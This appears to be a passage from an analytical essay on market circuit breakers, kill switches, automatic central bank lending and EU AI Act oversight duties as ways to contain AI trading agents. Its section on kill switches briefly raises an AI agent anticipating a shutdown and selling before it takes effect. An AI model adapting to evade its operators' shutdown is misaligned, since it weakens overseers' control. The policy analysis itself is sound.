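The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where a share could move only 7% a day, and found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, which is known as a magnet effect. They found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, which doesn't fit well with the idea that frightened sellers cause it. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that reached its limit moved into a short auction, so traders didn't have to fear being locked in.

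In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq records to study the single-share pauses introduced after the 2010 flash crash. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a better price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. Those increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that a pause calms the market, though a pause could still be worthwhile if the alternative is trading at a badly wrong price.

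A magnet effect is hard to measure because a price near its limit has usually been moving fast already and might have kept going without a limit. We can't tell from China's two bad days whether the limit sped up the fall or prices would have fallen just as fast without it. I don't think the evidence supports treating the effect as universal. It seems most likely where a halt is long and the next threshold is close, and least likely where trading soon resumes through an auction.

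### Kill switches and limits on orders

A halt stops everyone's trading, while a kill switch stops one automated system or cancels all its orders at once. When a trader or a monitoring program triggers the switch, the firm's system tells the exchanges to cancel every order that has not yet traded and blocks new ones. The switch can't reverse completed trades, so if Knight Capital had used one in 2012, it would still have owned whatever its router had already bought.

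A pre-trade limit works earlier, by checking each order before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a set credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks mistaken. The broker must control these checks itself, not leave them to its customers. The rule already required such controls when Knight's router failed, but nobody had made sure that Knight's worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had broken the rule.

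The EU has applied similar rules since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately. It must also limit the price, value and number of its orders, and its monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. These duties apply to both fixed-rule and learning algorithms.

One EU requirement divides the work between machine and person particularly well. After a trading strategy has repeated a set number of times, the system must automatically disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. Staff don't have to notice a fault within seconds, and they have time to decide whether to restart the strategy.

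Stopping a program can still harm the market if the program was buying. In the earlier example, funds' sales and other investors' purchases turned a 2% shock into a 2.5% fall. The fall would reach 4% if the buyers' programs all switched themselves off, but only about 1.5% if the sellers' programs did. A firm can see that its own program is losing money, but it usually can't tell which of these situations the market is in.

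### A switch for AI across the whole market

In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed this among the measures the Bank was considering, but Breeden was more tentative, saying that simulations could explore whether such guardrails were needed. The Bank is working on these simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, to find out which features of an AI agent's design lead to herding.

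Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". The speech's alternatives included agents whose goals take account of public policy as well as their owners' profit. This would build restraint into the agent's own choices, but someone would have to define that restraint precisely. An agent that holds back while others sell may also cost its owner money.

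A survey published in October 2026 by the Bank and the UK's conduct regulator suggests the need isn't yet urgent. According to Business Quarter, 80% of firms answering the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. However, these figures count all firms equally, and a few large firms could affect a market more than many small ones.

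Danielsson (2025) objects in *AI and financial stability* that firms can't simply turn off AI systems they need to function, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. A bank whose AI decides how much cash to hold and where to send it might be unable to meet its obligations if that AI were shut off. Some members of an industry group convened by the Bank of England made the same point, giving the example of a kill switch that shuts off a system and also blocks payments across the financial system (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

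This is a strong objection to switching off the models, but a weaker one to stopping their trades, because a market-wide trading halt leaves a bank's other systems running. Danielsson also points out that AI systems in different institutions may be interacting, which makes it hard to know which one to stop. Halting the whole market avoids that problem, but it also shuts out useful buyers.

Danielsson's remaining objection is that AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. An agent could do this without resisting its operators, by selling before the switch took effect, as investors do in Chen and colleagues' model. A switch that applied only to AI would give agents a reason to sell that nobody else had.

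How safely a firm can use a kill switch depends on what takes over afterwards. Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine's banks arranged to do in 2022. She was mainly discussing cyberattacks, but either arrangement would also make it safer to switch off a faulty agent. Without a backup, whoever operates the switch has to weigh the damage the agent might do against the certain damage from shutting it down.

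The Bank of England had not chosen a market-wide kill switch by November 2026. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes the use of AI agents in systemically important functions as still limited. It calls for arrangements for human involvement to evolve as agents become faster and more autonomous, and for an assessment of whether system-wide safeguards are adequate. A targeted kill switch would need information about which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, and the Committee wants firms to be able to trace this.

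### Promising support before the crisis

Halts and kill switches stop people from selling, whereas central bank support is meant to remove their reason to sell. Central banks have usually decided case by case whether to help, and have often left their intentions vague so that nobody could count on being rescued. This practice is called "constructive ambiguity".

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that discretionary central bank support will become too slow, because with AI a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They propose facilities that start to lend automatically when market indicators reach a set level. Banks, and perhaps other large institutions in important markets, could then get cash or securities without waiting for a committee to meet.

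They go further and claim that requiring human approval could make a crisis more likely. Their earlier model of runs helps explain why. With the numbers used before, institutions abandon any system that couldn't survive if 40% of them left. Suppose a system could survive losing only 35%, but central bank lending would let it survive losing another 20%. If everyone is sure the loans will arrive, the system can survive losing 55%, so they all stay and the central bank may never have to lend.

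If the institutions doubt that the central bank will act in time, only part of that 20% counts. A one-in-four chance of support adds five percentage points, which brings the system exactly to the 40% threshold. If the institutions think the chance is lower than that, they run. A committee that needs two days to approve a loan has almost no chance of stopping a one-hour run, even if it was certain to approve the loan.

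The argument is logical, but nobody has tested it on a real run among AI systems. The Bank of England's support for the gilt market in 2022 worked even though people took a night to decide on it, because the forced selling was slow enough for them to act in time. A human decision becomes counterproductive only if the run is much faster than that and the institutions know it.

Like a stop order, an automatic trigger operates regardless of why prices are falling. The Bank's staff knew in 2022 that funds were selling gilts to raise collateral, but a rule based only on prices might also have triggered lending if investors had correctly decided that the bonds were worth less.

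Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a more ambitious facility in which the central bank's own AI would query the AI systems of private firms, simulate their reactions and choose an intervention. It could then act automatically or with a person supervising. This fits awkwardly with their argument that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because it has too little data to learn from. A simple lending rule has the same weakness, but people can at least work out beforehand what it will do.

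#### Does a guarantee invite risk?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. In the run example, a guarantee makes a system that can survive the loss of 35% of its institutions as safe as one that can survive 55%. Its members may respond by borrowing more, until the system could survive the loss of only 20% without help. With the guarantee, the system is then back at the 40% threshold, and a failure of the facility would do much more damage than before.

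Danielsson replies that a clear trigger can keep moral hazard low. If firms know that the central bank will step in after a certain fall, they have no reason to prepare strategies that pay only if prices fall further. That removes one motive for a run, but a fund that no longer fears a larger fall may still borrow more. Danielsson accepts that firms could game a badly designed trigger. For example, funds that needed cash might hold back from buying just above the trigger price so that the central bank would step in.

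If a central bank promises to buy bonds at a fixed price, it takes on any further loss. If it lends against them instead, the owner still bears the loss as long as she can repay the loan. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest fixing collateral requirements and haircuts in advance. A haircut is the difference between the value of the collateral and the loan, so with a 10% haircut a fund with £100 million of gilts could borrow £90 million.

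Private lenders can protect themselves with haircuts, which means lending less than the collateral is worth, but they don't always do so. According to the Bank of England's November record, haircuts on much private lending against gilts are low and often zero, which allows funds to borrow heavily. The Bank is considering minimum haircuts for this market. A promise of emergency lending would be less risky if such a rule already limited how much funds could borrow.

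#### The Bank of England's facility for non-banks

The Bank already has a facility that it set up in advance but opens at its own discretion. In January 2025, it invited pension schemes, insurers and the leveraged funds that had been in trouble in 2022 to sign up for its Contingent NBFI Repo Facility. (NBFI stands for non-bank financial institution, and a repo is in effect a loan secured on bonds.) If severe trouble threatens the gilt market, the Bank can open the facility and lend cash against gilts, so participants don't have to sell them.

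| | Gilt purchases in 2022 | Bank of England's facility | Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Sellers in the Bank's auctions | Institutions that signed up beforehand | Banks, and perhaps other large institutions |
| Form of support | The Bank buys gilts | The Bank lends against gilts | Lending against collateral |
| Who decides when it starts | Officials | Officials | A preset trigger, or a central bank's AI |

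The paperwork and collateral arrangements are settled before the crisis, a step Silicon Valley Bank had failed to take for its own borrowing. Officials still decide whether the trouble justifies opening the facility, which keeps the judgement that an automatic trigger would remove, but also some of the delay and uncertainty that worry Danielsson and Uthemann. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they write that crisis facilities that depend on human decisions, and even committee meetings, are likely to be too slow.

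The Bank's version seems better for a crisis that unfolds over a day, because preparation removes most of the delay and officials can still refuse. It would be too slow for one that unfolds in ten minutes. A trading halt could give officials more time to open the facility, but only in markets that an exchange can halt. It would not stop most gilt trading, which takes place directly between dealers and their clients, or prevent depositors from moving money out of a bank, which they can do at any hour.

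### What the law requires people to oversee

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. The Act also requires measures to help them stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

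This requires more than putting a person in front of a screen, and it includes the authority to stop the system, which Knight's staff lacked. But the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

The duty covers only part of finance. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include trading algorithms or the systems banks use to manage their cash. Separate EU rules require order limits and kill switches for trading algorithms.

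In infrastructure, the list covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital systems, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. It therefore would not cover the relays that disconnected plants in Spain or the counters that moved Virginia's data centres to backup power, although both acted without human approval.

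These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws.

Even then, a stop button won't suit every system. Stopping an AI that schedules power line repairs would usually do no harm. But in a collapse like Spain's, an operator would barely have time to press the button, and switching off an AI that controls voltage could remove the control that was keeping the grid running.
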